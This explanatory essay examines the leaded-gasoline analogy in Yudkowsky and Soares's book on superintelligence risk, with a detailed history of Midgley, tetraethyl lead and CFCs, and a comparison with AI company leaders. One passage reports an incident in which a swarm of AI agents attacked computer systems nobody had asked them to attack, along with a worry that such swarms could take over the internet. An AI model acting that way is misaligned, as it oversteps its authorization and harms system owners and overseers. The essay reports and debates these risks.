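# The Leaded Gasoline Analogy: Thomas Midgley and the Makers of Advanced AI

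## What the book uses Thomas Midgley's story to say

The leaded gasoline analogy compares the people building advanced artificial intelligence with Thomas Midgley Jr., the engineer who developed leaded gasoline and insisted that it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). According to the book's *Media Kit*, Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They write about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that, by default,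 humanity loses control of such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI worldwide.

In December 1921, Midgley announced that traces of lead in gasoline prevented engine knock, mistimed ignition that wastes power and damages engines (Sutton, *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*). He also helped develop Freon, one of the chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants (CFCs) that turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Lienhard (1992) treats the two inventions together as his legacy.

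### The parable in Chapter 12

Andrew Miller notes in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* that every chapter of the book opens with a parable. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes one that begins with a statement that nothing like it ever happened. Midgley's story did happen, so unlike an invented tale, it serves as evidence for the point it illustrates, and readers can check it against the record.

The story appears in Chapter 12, "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist," which is about how people talk, or avoid talking, about the danger. According to *Resources for Chapter 12*, the printed chapter covers, among other topics, how scientists and engineers discuss the problem, how policymakers discuss it (or don't), and what benefits people imagine could outweigh catastrophic risks that they acknowledge.

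The clearest statement of what the book takes from Midgley's story is in its free online supplement, which extends each chapter. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page in that supplement, mentions "poor Thomas Midgley, Jr., discussed in the parable for Chapter 12," and says he gave himself a good deal of lead poisoning "with the same lead he insisted was safe." As the book uses it, the parable is mainly about a man injured by a product he made and vouched for.

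Reviewers also read the story as a lesson about proof. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and agrees with the book's thesis if "probably" is added before "dies," says in his *Book Review* that there were many clear warning signs that putting lead in gasoline was a bad idea, but nothing definitive. The practice therefore went on for a long time and did great harm. An unsigned study guide, Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*, has much the same reading: Midgley stands for an industry that protected a profitable technology by demanding impossible levels of proof from its critics. The guide is a weak source, though on this point it fits what Mowshowitz reports.

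Of these accounts, only the same guide reports that the book brings up Freon as well as lead. Yudkowsky and Soares's own supplement page and Mowshowitz mention only lead. The guide is an unsigned summary, which is weak evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares use the CFC story, so CFCs are best treated as part of Midgley's life and not as part of their argument.

The chapter uses lead as one case in a wider pattern. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) quotes the book's claim that the past offers many "examples of catastrophic risk being minimised and ignored," including leaded gasoline and the Chornobyl nuclear disaster. The reviewer replies that history is also full of failed predictions of doom. *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped program, quotes the same line and adds the Titanic to the examples. It also quotes a passage arguing that when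 authority figures insist a disaster cannot occur, people have trouble believing in it "even after it has begun."

According to Ethics Unwrapped, the book says people play such risks down partly because of incentives. AI researchers and investors stand to gain riches and glory, and some simply enjoy a very hard puzzle. The book borrows Upton Sinclair's remark that people struggle to understand a thing when they are paid not to understand it. It also points to optimism, which it considers normal for a scientific community in its early days, and says AI researchers are in denial about how hard it is to make an AI's aims match human interests.

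So the story carries two lessons, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that Midgley, the maker, was confident and wrong. The second is that everybody else went on buying and permitting the product as the warnings accumulated. The supplement emphasizes the first lesson, and Mowshowitz's summary emphasizes the second.

### Why build something that would kill its builder?

The supplement page answers a question expected from many readers: why is anyone trying to build superintelligence if it would kill everyone, including the people who build it?

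A serious objection to the book underlies the question. AI developers are clever, they know the technology better than their critics do, and they would die along with everyone else, so their willingness to carry on looks like evidence that the danger is small.

Yudkowsky and Soares first consider a cynical reply from game theory. An engineer at OpenAI might believe that disaster is likely but that resigning would change almost nothing, since OpenAI would continue, and Google would continue even if OpenAI stopped. Meanwhile, the job pays a six- or seven-figure salary and offers a chance of power if things go well. Yudkowsky and Soares see some truth in this and quote Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realized the work would go on with or without him, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. But they think the explanation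 is overdone and does not describe most of the people involved.

The book's preferred answer starts from history. It describes inventors killing themselves by mistake as "no anomaly at all" and gives four cases.

- **Max Valier**, an Austrian rocketry pioneer, had built a working rocket car, rocket train and rocket plane by 1929. One of his experimental engines exploded in 1930 and killed him. His apprentice went on to develop better safety precautions.
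- **Ronald Fisher** was a founder of modern statistics. In the 1960s, others used his findings to argue before Congress that the link between cigarettes and lung cancer might not be causal. Fisher smoked, and he died of colon cancer, which the authors say long-term smokers get 39 percent more often than non-smokers.
- **Isaac Newton** spent decades on alchemy, and the authors write that mercury poisoning drove him to sickness and partial insanity.
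- **Thomas Midgley** poisoned himself with lead.

The book's four examples are less alike than they look. By its account, only Valier was plainly killed by something he had built. Fisher trusted a bad argument about a product that other people sold, and the book says there is only a "statistically decent chance" that it harmed him. Taken at face value, the book's 39 percent figure implies that smoking accounts for a little over a quarter of colon cancers among long-term smokers (0.39 divided by 1.39), so Fisher's cancer more probably had some other cause. Newton hurt himself in a private pursuit. Midgley is the only one the book describes as making a product, insisting that it was safe and then coming to harm from it, so he is the closest of the four to an AI executive who reassures the public.

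Four chosen cases can show that people sometimes build things that hurt them, but they can't establish the book's claim that this is "not all that rare," which is about frequency. The book may not need that claim. The objection it is answering depends on the assumption that people do not, knowingly or unknowingly, build what will hurt them, and a few clear exceptions are enough to make that assumption unsafe.

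The historical answer also differs from the cynical one about what builders believe. In the cynical answer, the game-theory engineer believes in the danger and proceeds anyway. In the historical one, Yudkowsky and Soares say that Midgley, Fisher and Newton "deluded themselves" into thinking that something dangerous was safe. They acknowledge that this fits AI imperfectly, since several heads of AI companies say openly that the danger is real. They therefore also point to a field that has grown used to high risks, attachment to hopeful ideas that are hard to test, and a gap between what people say about extinction and what they expect to happen to them. They also suspect that anyone who fully believed in the danger never founded an AI company.

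They conclude that it hardly matters which explanation is right. They argue that behavior that pays people well at first but hurts them later for obscure reasons "shows up all the time in history books."

### The story in interviews and publicity

Yudkowsky used the leaded gasoline analogy again on Chris Williamson's podcast *Modern Wisdom*, in an episode of October 25, 2025. According to a published summary of the episode, Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), he discussed lead alongside cigarettes. He argued that leaded gasoline damaged millions of developing brains for a trivial benefit, either slightly more efficient fuel or some convenience in manufacturing, and that cigarette companies also did damage out of all proportion to their profits. In his account, people in both industries first convinced themselves that they were doing no harm, and could then oppose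 regulation with a clear conscience. He suggested that the leaders of AI companies may be just as sincere in their denials.

A listener who replied to a post in *Foyle's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, similarly remembered the example as a story about companies and their scientists who would not admit that their product was harmful, "even to their own detriment." The listener also thought most of the analogies in the interview came from the book.

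The spoken version is about whole industries, and Midgley's name appears in neither account of the interview. It also gives much more attention than the supplement page does to the imbalance between small gains and enormous harm. Both versions claim that the people responsible were sincere, and the analogy depends on that claim. If the makers of leaded gasoline had simply lied, the natural lesson would be to look for liars at AI companies. But an executive who would die with everyone else has little reason to lie about that danger. Self-deception is harder to rule out, because someone who is honest and shares the risk can still be mistaken.

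The story seems to have played little part in the book's official promotion. The *Media Kit* consists of author biographies, endorsements and press images, and does not mention Midgley or lead.

### The argument, step by step

Laid out as premises, the argument from Midgley runs like this:

1. Midgley had strong reasons to want leaded gasoline to be safe, because his work and his employers' profits depended on it.
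2. There were warning signs that it was dangerous, though no definitive proof.
3. Midgley insisted that it was safe, and he poisoned himself with lead.
4. So a capable builder can vouch for a product, share in the risk, and be wrong.
5. AI developers also stand to gain a great deal from their product, and they also work amid warnings that fall short of proof.
6. Therefore their assurances, and their willingness to go ahead at risk to their own lives, are weak evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

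The first three premises are historical claims. The fourth follows from them, since one example is enough to show that something can happen. The fifth is the comparison, and most of the dispute about the analogy belongs there.

The premises fall slightly short of establishing the conclusion. An assurance is good evidence of safety only if builders are much likelier to give it when the product is safe than when it is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of people who build safe products vouch for them, and that 90 percent of people who build dangerous ones do too. A listener who was 50 percent confident that a product was safe should then become only about 51 percent confident after hearing its builder vouch for it. Midgley's case suggests that money and pride can push the second percentage up toward the first, but one case can't show how far.

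AI developers' assurances about safety are such weak evidence that they barely change what a listener should believe. Discounting them is not by itself a reason to believe that superintelligence is deadly, just as an advertiser's praise doesn't show that the goods are bad.

The book relies on other arguments for that, which Miller's review presents as a series of claims. A capable AI would develop preferences of its own (Chapter 3), and those preferences would not match human values (Chapter 4). The AI would pursue them by eliminating humanity (Chapter 5), and it would succeed (Chapter 6). People could not learn to manage the threat by trial and error, because they would not survive the first failure (Chapter 11). The authors conclude that AI development must stop. On Miller's reading, the argument needs every one of these claims, but Chapter 12 does not supply any of them. He groups it with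 the closing chapters, on why the people who could act are failing to do so.

A reader could therefore accept everything the authors say about Midgley and still reject their thesis, perhaps because they doubt that an AI would want anything at all. It is also possible to accept the thesis while finding the comparison unfair to AI developers. The parable can remove one reason for dismissing the book, the thought that the builders would surely have stopped if the danger were real. In the *Modern Wisdom* interview, Yudkowsky himself treated the case that superintelligence would kill everyone as separate from any analysis of its builders' motives.

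## What Midgley and his employers knew about lead and CFCs

People who vouch for a dangerous product may honestly believe it is safe, may have talked themselves into believing so, or may know it is dangerous and hide it. Midgley and his employers claimed that the exhaust from leaded gasoline would not hurt the public, that workers who followed instructions could make the additive safely, and that no other substance would do the same job. They knew more about some of these claims than about others.

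### Engine knock and the alternatives to lead

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before burning it. Higher compression gets more power or mileage from each gallon, but poor fuel ignites too early under high pressure and the engine knocks. Knock therefore limited how efficient an engine could be. The problem grew after the First World War as refiners turned to lower-grade oil, and geologists expected American reserves to last only another 20 or 30 years, according to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2003).

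Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), put Midgley to work on engine knock in 1916. Midgley found that iodine stopped it but was expensive and corrosive. Aniline also worked, but he doubted people would put up with the smell of the exhaust. He charted groups of elements on a peg board by how well each suppressed knock, and the pattern pointed to lead. On December 9, 1921, his laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, was highly effective. In a second paper also called *ETHYL*, Kovarik (2005) puts the dose at two to four grams per gallon of gasoline, at a cost of about a penny.

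Midgley already knew of a substitute. Ethyl alcohol, the alcohol in drinks, also prevents knock, and engineers had been running engines on it for decades. In October 1921, two months before the lead test, he drove a car fueled with gasoline containing 30 percent alcohol from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis, where he told the audience that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages."

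Alcohol lost to tetraethyl lead partly because so much more of it was needed. Three grams of tetraethyl lead prevented knock in a gallon of gasoline about as well as a pint and a half of alcohol. In 1921 the United States had around 100 million gallons of industrial alcohol, and drivers wanted 8.3 billion gallons of gasoline. Kettering said that replacing gasoline altogether would require more than half the country's farmland. Kovarik objects that nobody needed to replace it, since a 20 percent blend would have prevented knock and used only about 9 percent of the grain and sugar crops. He has a point about the land, but a fifth of 8.3 billion gallons is about 1.7 billion, some 17 times the alcohol then available, so distillers would first have had to expand enormously.

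The cost of alcohol is less certain. In 1921, Midgley put the cost of alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company cited 10 to 20 cents in 1925. Patents mattered as well. Type Investigations, in a hostile history of the lead business, points out that anyone with a still could make alcohol, so GM stood to earn nothing from it. A patent on tetraethyl lead could bring in a royalty on nearly every gallon of gasoline sold. In March 1923, Midgley wrote to Kettering that they could count on at least a fifth of the market, at three cents a gallon. Kovarik calculates that this would have brought in about $36 million a year before costs.

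GM had commercial reasons to prefer lead, and some practical ones, but by 1925 its researchers denied that they had ever had a choice. In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent engine knock. Yet in March 1923 he had warned a Navy lieutenant not to use it on a round-the-world flight because it was causing trouble with spark plugs and valves. He recommended a blend of gasoline, benzene and alcohol instead.

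Of all the companies' claims, Midgley's statement that lead was the only material for preventing knock comes closest to a plain lie. A few months after his speech, an executive at Standard Oil of New Jersey, GM's partner in the lead business, wrote to Kettering that benzene blends matched or beat leaded gasoline at preventing knock. Standard was by then selling one around Baltimore and Washington, which counts against the charitable reading that Midgley meant the only *affordable* material.

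### The warnings of 1922 and Midgley's poisoning

The claim that exhaust was harmless is different, because nobody had measured anything. On October 11, 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that the additive was a "serious menace to the public health." He thought lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets, and he reported several serious cases of lead poisoning in early production. Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that an assistant surgeon general then proposed experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on industry for the data.

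In December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the industrialist Pierre du Pont, whose family's chemical company would make the additive, whether anyone had considered its effects on public health. Midgley replied on December 30 that the companies had thought about the question very seriously, though "no actual experimental data has been taken." He still expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

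Scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale also warned Midgley and Kettering in private letters. A chemist in Potsdam with long experience of tetraethyl lead called it "a creeping and malicious poison" and blamed it for the death of one of his dissertation examiners. Du Pont had told his brother in March 1922 that tetraethyl lead was very poisonous if absorbed through the skin, Type Investigations reports.

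By January 1923 Midgley was ill. He turned down three speaking engagements, explained that after about a year of work with organic lead "my lungs have been affected," and went to Miami for fresh air. Leaded gasoline went on sale in Dayton that February. Midgley was in Florida when he wrote his letter about three cents a gallon.

The book's parable relies on this poisoning, which is weaker evidence of bad faith than it first appears. Midgley had worked with concentrated lead compounds in a laboratory, whereas drivers would use tetraethyl lead diluted more than a thousandfold. He could fall ill from the concentrated compounds and still sincerely believe that the diluted form was harmless. Frank Howard of Standard Oil recalled in 1960 that Midgley used to point out how much lead there already was in Dayton's tap water, and that this had seemed to his colleagues "to settle the problem." Howard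 was an interested witness remembering events more than 30 years old. But in his account, the men found an argument they liked and stopped looking, which sounds more like self-deception than fraud.

### Deaths at Bayway

By 1924, these companies must have known that the concentrate was dangerous to handle. Two workers died at GM's Dayton plant that April, and others died at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Type Investigations says the Dayton deaths reportedly left Midgley depressed enough to consider giving up the lead program, though other accounts say this of the Dayton staff as a whole. Two months later, Kettering urged DuPont to speed up production.

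In August 1924, GM and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and Standard began making it at its Bayway refinery in New Jersey. DuPont engineers who visited in September found the safety precautions "grossly inadequate." Making the additive, which workers called "loony gas," exposed them to concentrated vapor because they had to open the reaction vessels between stages and squeeze half-molten lead between grates with shovels and boots. Between October 26 and 30, five of the 49 workers died and 35 more suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Some later accounts give six or seven deaths at Bayway, but newspapers at the time reported five, and Rosner and Markowitz use that number.

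On October 30, Midgley met reporters at Standard's headquarters in New York. He washed his hands in tetraethyl lead, dried them on his handkerchief and held a bottle under his nose for a minute. "I'm not taking any chance whatever," he said, and added that he wouldn't be even if he did it every day. He insisted that inhaling the fumes briefly could not have caused the victims' symptoms, but the Bayway men had breathed them day after day.

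Midgley also blamed workers at another plant for failing to appreciate "the dangers of constant absorption of the fluid by their hands and arms." If constant absorption was dangerous, he could not safely have washed his hands in the fluid every day. He had spent part of the previous year recovering from lead poisoning, so it's hard to believe the performance showed honest confidence.

The companies also controlled what independent scientists could publish. In September 1923, GM arranged to pay the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, on condition that the Bureau issue no progress reports to the press. The following year, the Ethyl Corporation obtained the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication. Bureau staff left the word "lead" out of their internal letters in case a newspaper obtained them.

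The Bureau released its report on October 31, the day after the last Bayway death, and judged the danger to the public to be remote. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's foremost authority on lead, was among the critics who noted that the researchers had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

### The 1925 conference

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline after Bayway. Cumming called a national conference in Washington for May 20, 1925, and the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales that month. Howard presented the industry's main argument at the conference. He said that modern civilization depended on oil and motors, that tetraethyl lead was an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and that the companies could not give it up over a mere possibility of harm.

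Yandell Henderson was a Yale physiologist who studied poison gases and car exhaust. In an April 21 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had already predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Hamilton accepted that a company might control conditions inside a factory, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" She urged the industry to drop lead and find something else to stop knock.

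Much of the argument was about who had the burden of proof. Henderson wanted the makers to show that the additive was harmless before they sold it widely. Many health officials thought it unfair to ban a useful product until somebody had shown that it hurt people. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health said that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal some poisonings.

Few people knew that Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. Rosner (2026) recounts in *manipulating science manipulating us* that he had also written an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* endorsing the additive's "complete safety." In private he agreed with a colleague who said that lead did not belong in the human body, but he feared that such restrictions would stop progress.

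The meeting broke up after less than seven hours without discussing alternatives. It left the question to a committee of experts, who examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. They found that men exposed to leaded gasoline stored more lead in their bodies, but saw no clear cases of lead poisoning from its use. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds" for a ban. They also warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to pay for further research. The government never did, and leaded gasoline was back on sale by May.

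### Kehoe's threshold, and how it fell

Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical director, took over the research instead. He ran a laboratory in Cincinnati that GM, DuPont and Ethyl had paid for. For about four decades, industry funded nearly all research on the health effects of leaded gasoline.

Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the human body, that the body excretes it about as fast as it takes it in, and that it is harmless below a certain level. He put that level at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults and 60 for children, and said the public was far below it.

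In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee describe how Kehoe concluded that lead in the body was normal. In his early studies, he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other workers at the same plant and found lead in both groups. His critics replied that the other workers had probably breathed the fumes too. Kehoe eventually accepted this and went to a remote farming village in Mexico, where he found lead again.

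Under this scheme, finding lead in a member of the public proved nothing, because everybody had some. Critics had to find sick people whose blood lead was below the threshold, and the companies they were criticizing funded nearly all the studies that might have found them. Kehoe still held this view in June 1966, when he told a Senate committee there was no evidence of danger to public health, according to a transcript from ToxicDocs.

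By then Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had undermined the claim that so much lead was natural. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, water and his own hair kept contaminating the samples. Once he learned to keep it out, he realized that earlier researchers had mistaken typical modern levels for natural ones. In 1965 he wrote that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and favored printing it so that others could demolish it. Ice cores and seabed sediments later supported Patterson.

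Herbert Needleman, who studied lead in children, challenged the idea that lead is harmless below a certain threshold. In the 1970s he and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren, since teeth record past exposure better than blood does. After they adjusted for social class and other factors, every measure of school performance fell as lead levels rose. In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. A law firm representing Ethyl suggested a second investigation, which the National Institutes of Health opened in 1991. Both investigations cleared him.

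### How leaded gasoline ended

On November 28, 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the first federal limits, a maximum average of 1.7 grams of lead per gallon by July 1975, falling to 0.6 grams by July 1978 (EPA, 1973). Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) how much it owed to independent scientists. The Ethyl Corporation sued and won in 1974, then lost on appeal in 1976. The court held that the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate without proof of actual harm, which is close to what Henderson had wanted in 1925.

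Health was not the only reason for the change. Carmakers were fitting catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits, and lead ruined them.

The US ban on selling leaded gasoline for road vehicles took effect on January 1, 1996, when leaded fuel was down to 0.6 percent of gasoline sales, according to EPA (1996). Aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and boats could still use it. Many sources date the ban to 1986, but EPA (1985) only cut the lead limit to 0.10 grams per gallon from January 1, 1986. The Conversation dates the worldwide end of leaded car fuel to August 2021, when Algeria became the last country to ban it.

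Estimates of the total harm are rough. Type Investigations, working partly from a 1988 federal report to Congress, estimated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposure to lead from gasoline between 1927 and 1987. That figure counts children exposed above the levels officials then considered toxic, not children who fell ill. Blood tests give firmer evidence. The average blood lead level in American children under six was 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s. By 1996, Kovarik reports, it had fallen to 3.6. Gasoline was not their only source of lead, but the drop closely followed the removal of lead from gasoline, and other countries saw the same pattern.

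### Were the critics right only in hindsight?

Historians disagree sharply about the makers of leaded gasoline. Kovarik describes an older group of historians who treated the discovery as a model of planned research. The letters of 1922 show that GM was aware of the potential danger, but one of this group, Joseph Robert, claimed in 1983 that it had not been.

A better argument for the companies is that the critics had a strong suspicion and no proof. Much of the support for this comes from Rosner and Markowitz, although they side with the critics. They call the evidence available in 1925 ambiguous and say most public health professionals did not agree with Hamilton and Henderson. The president of the American Public Health Association saw nothing in big-city statistics to justify a ban. Frederick Flinn, a Columbia researcher paid by Ethyl, confided that the more he worked with the additive,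 the more confused he became about whether it was a real public hazard.

The critics also got some things wrong. Henderson warned in 1924 that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among passers-by, but the 1926 committee traced every reported death and serious injury to making or blending the additive.

On the other side, Rosner quotes a 1985 editorial by David Ozonoff, a professor of public health, who wrote that people in the 1920s knew enough about lead "to have instituted effective preventive measures at that time." Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead, so he has a stake in the question.

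Both sides have a case, because they are answering different questions. Nobody in 1925 could have shown that exhaust was making children do worse at school. But it was already clear that the companies had not checked whether the exhaust was safe, since Midgley had told the Surgeon General so in 1922. The companies may well have believed that it was harmless, but they controlled the research that could have tested that belief and defended it by denying that alternatives to lead existed. Yudkowsky's picture of people who had first convinced themselves fits what the companies said about exhaust but not what they said about alcohol.

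### CFCs

CFCs, Midgley's other famous invention, have a different history. In the late 1920s refrigerators ran on toxic, flammable or explosive gases such as ammonia, sulfur dioxide and propane, and GM's Frigidaire division wanted something safer. Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne settled on a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, the first CFC, which they named Freon. It did not burn, and it was far less poisonous than the gases it replaced. Midgley said it was safe, and he was right about every danger people then knew to look for.

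The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, thirty years after Midgley's death.

Warnings about leaded gasoline were dismissed, but no one foresaw the harm from CFCs. Independent tests of exhaust in 1923, or listening to Clark and Henderson, could have kept lead out of gasoline. With CFCs, even a scrupulous company would have had no reason to test what its refrigerant did to the upper atmosphere. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out CFCs, 13 years after Molina and Rowland identified the danger. The first federal limits on lead in gasoline came 51 years after Clark's letter.

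## Whether AI developers resemble Midgley

Midgley told reporters that he wasn't taking any chance whatever, while several heads of AI companies say nearly the opposite about what they are building. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that the story with AI labs "isn't quite so simple" as Midgley's self-deception.

### What AI leaders say about the danger

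Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him putting the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he gave a figure of 25 percent at a conference on September 17, 2025. He repeated the full range in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), describing it as the chance of civilizational collapse. People could survive a collapse, so his estimate is not quite for the outcome the book predicts.

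Amodei's view of what to do has changed more than his number. In September, he called for the industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wrote that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. In November, he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

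Sam Altman wrote shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. In July 2025 he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen." Both men responded favorably to Amodei's September proposal, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

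On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI's aims match human interests), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." He also said that current risks are low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026).

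These AI leaders largely agree with outside experts, whereas the lead companies contradicted experts such as Alice Hamilton. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes this point in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an October essay about whether company warnings are sincere. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

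One exception is Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, who runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Of the people Alexander discusses, he is in the position most like Midgley's, but that doesn't make him wrong.

### Why they carry on

Yudkowsky and Soares offer several explanations for why people warn that AI is dangerous and build it anyway. The best documented is the belief that somebody else will build it if they don't. Musk has given this as his own reason. Coxon says researchers at both companies see the hazards clearly and continue because they think a competitor would move faster. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks Amodei reasons the same way in his January 2026 essay.

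In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares are more skeptical about one version of this, the claim that China would get there first. They guess that AI researchers seized on that reason late because it sounded right. They argue that anyone who sincerely feared both outcomes would at least have raised the idea of a treaty. That argument is weaker now in Amodei's case, since his September plan includes coordinating with China on safety. Alexander also shows that Amodei was worrying about an AI arms race in 2017 at OpenAI, where he hired a policy adviser who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body.

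Another explanation is that the field has grown used to high risks. Besides Amodei's estimate, Yudkowsky and Soares cite one from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." They infer that habit explains why such numbers cause so little alarm, and support this with a precedent from medicine. From the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients per 10,000 died from anesthesia, and the rate barely moved for more than two decades. Then, in the 1980s, a simple set of monitoring standards cut it by a factor of 100. Anesthetists had studied the deaths extensively, but their record looked good compared with the rest of medicine. This may be a better comparison for AI developers than Midgley is, because anesthetists knew about the danger and tolerated it.

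People are known to be over-optimistic, and psychologists call the tendency to underestimate how long and hard a project will be the planning fallacy. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' letters about the site, and admits to at most a 20 percent chance of trouble. They think AI leaders' estimates sound like the contractor's, but nobody has shown that those estimates come from over-optimism. Hubinger's admission fits their complaint that companies have no detailed plan, but not their picture of people infatuated with a solution.

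The most speculative explanation is that AI leaders say the danger is real without feeling it. The supplement hedges this explanation with many phrases like "we suspect" and "our guess." It suggests that talk of doom attracted money and respect around 2015, and that many of the people talking never pictured their own friends and families dead. Alexander has good evidence against the mercenary motive in Amodei's case. Amodei was already debating the risk with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI existed and while Amodei worked outside the tech industry.

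It is hard to see what could settle what Amodei felt. The suspicion that nobody who fully believed in the danger founded an AI company is no easier to test, because anyone who holds it can take the founding itself as proof that the founder didn't understand, whatever he says or does afterward.

This explanation isn't needed for the few people who don't regard human extinction as unacceptable. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a minority view.

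### The bridge comparison

To show how strange the stated risks are, Yudkowsky and Soares compare them with the standards of bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. A 10 percent risk is 10,000 times as high as that limit, and 25 percent, the top of Amodei's range, is 25,000 times as high.

Amodei's figure has no time limit, but Hubinger's 10 percent covers a decade, which is roughly 1 percent a year. The bridge standard works out to about 1 in 5 million a year, so Hubinger's figure is around 50,000 times higher, and a bridge collapse can kill only the people on or near the bridge.

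These multiples look more exact than they are. An engineer calculates the risk to a bridge from measurements, and people have built thousands of bridges. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is a judgment, and so is any multiple calculated from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this objection in a footnote. They agree that the AI figures rest mostly on intuition, but say this makes matters worse. They argue that an intuitive estimate can be too low as easily as too high, and that people have a further reason to worry when a field can't calculate its risks while its products grow more capable.

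They are right that the uncertainty of the estimates is not reassuring by itself. Even if Amodei's 10 percent were a thousand times too high, the true risk would be 1 in 10,000, still ten times the bridge limit. A developer could rebut the comparison only by arguing that the danger is negligible, which the leaders quoted here don't do.

Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and says that careful choices can make the risks "very small." That may be true, but it describes what he hopes to achieve, whereas a bridge engineer has to reduce the risk before the bridge opens to traffic. The two cases also differ because an engineer who refuses to build may prevent the bridge from being built, while OpenAI and Google would still be developing AI if Anthropic stopped.

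### Money

Like Midgley, who hoped for three cents a gallon, AI developers have a financial incentive, but on a far larger scale. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever. Ethics Unwrapped adds that people are reluctant to abandon a project they have already spent money on, even when they should.

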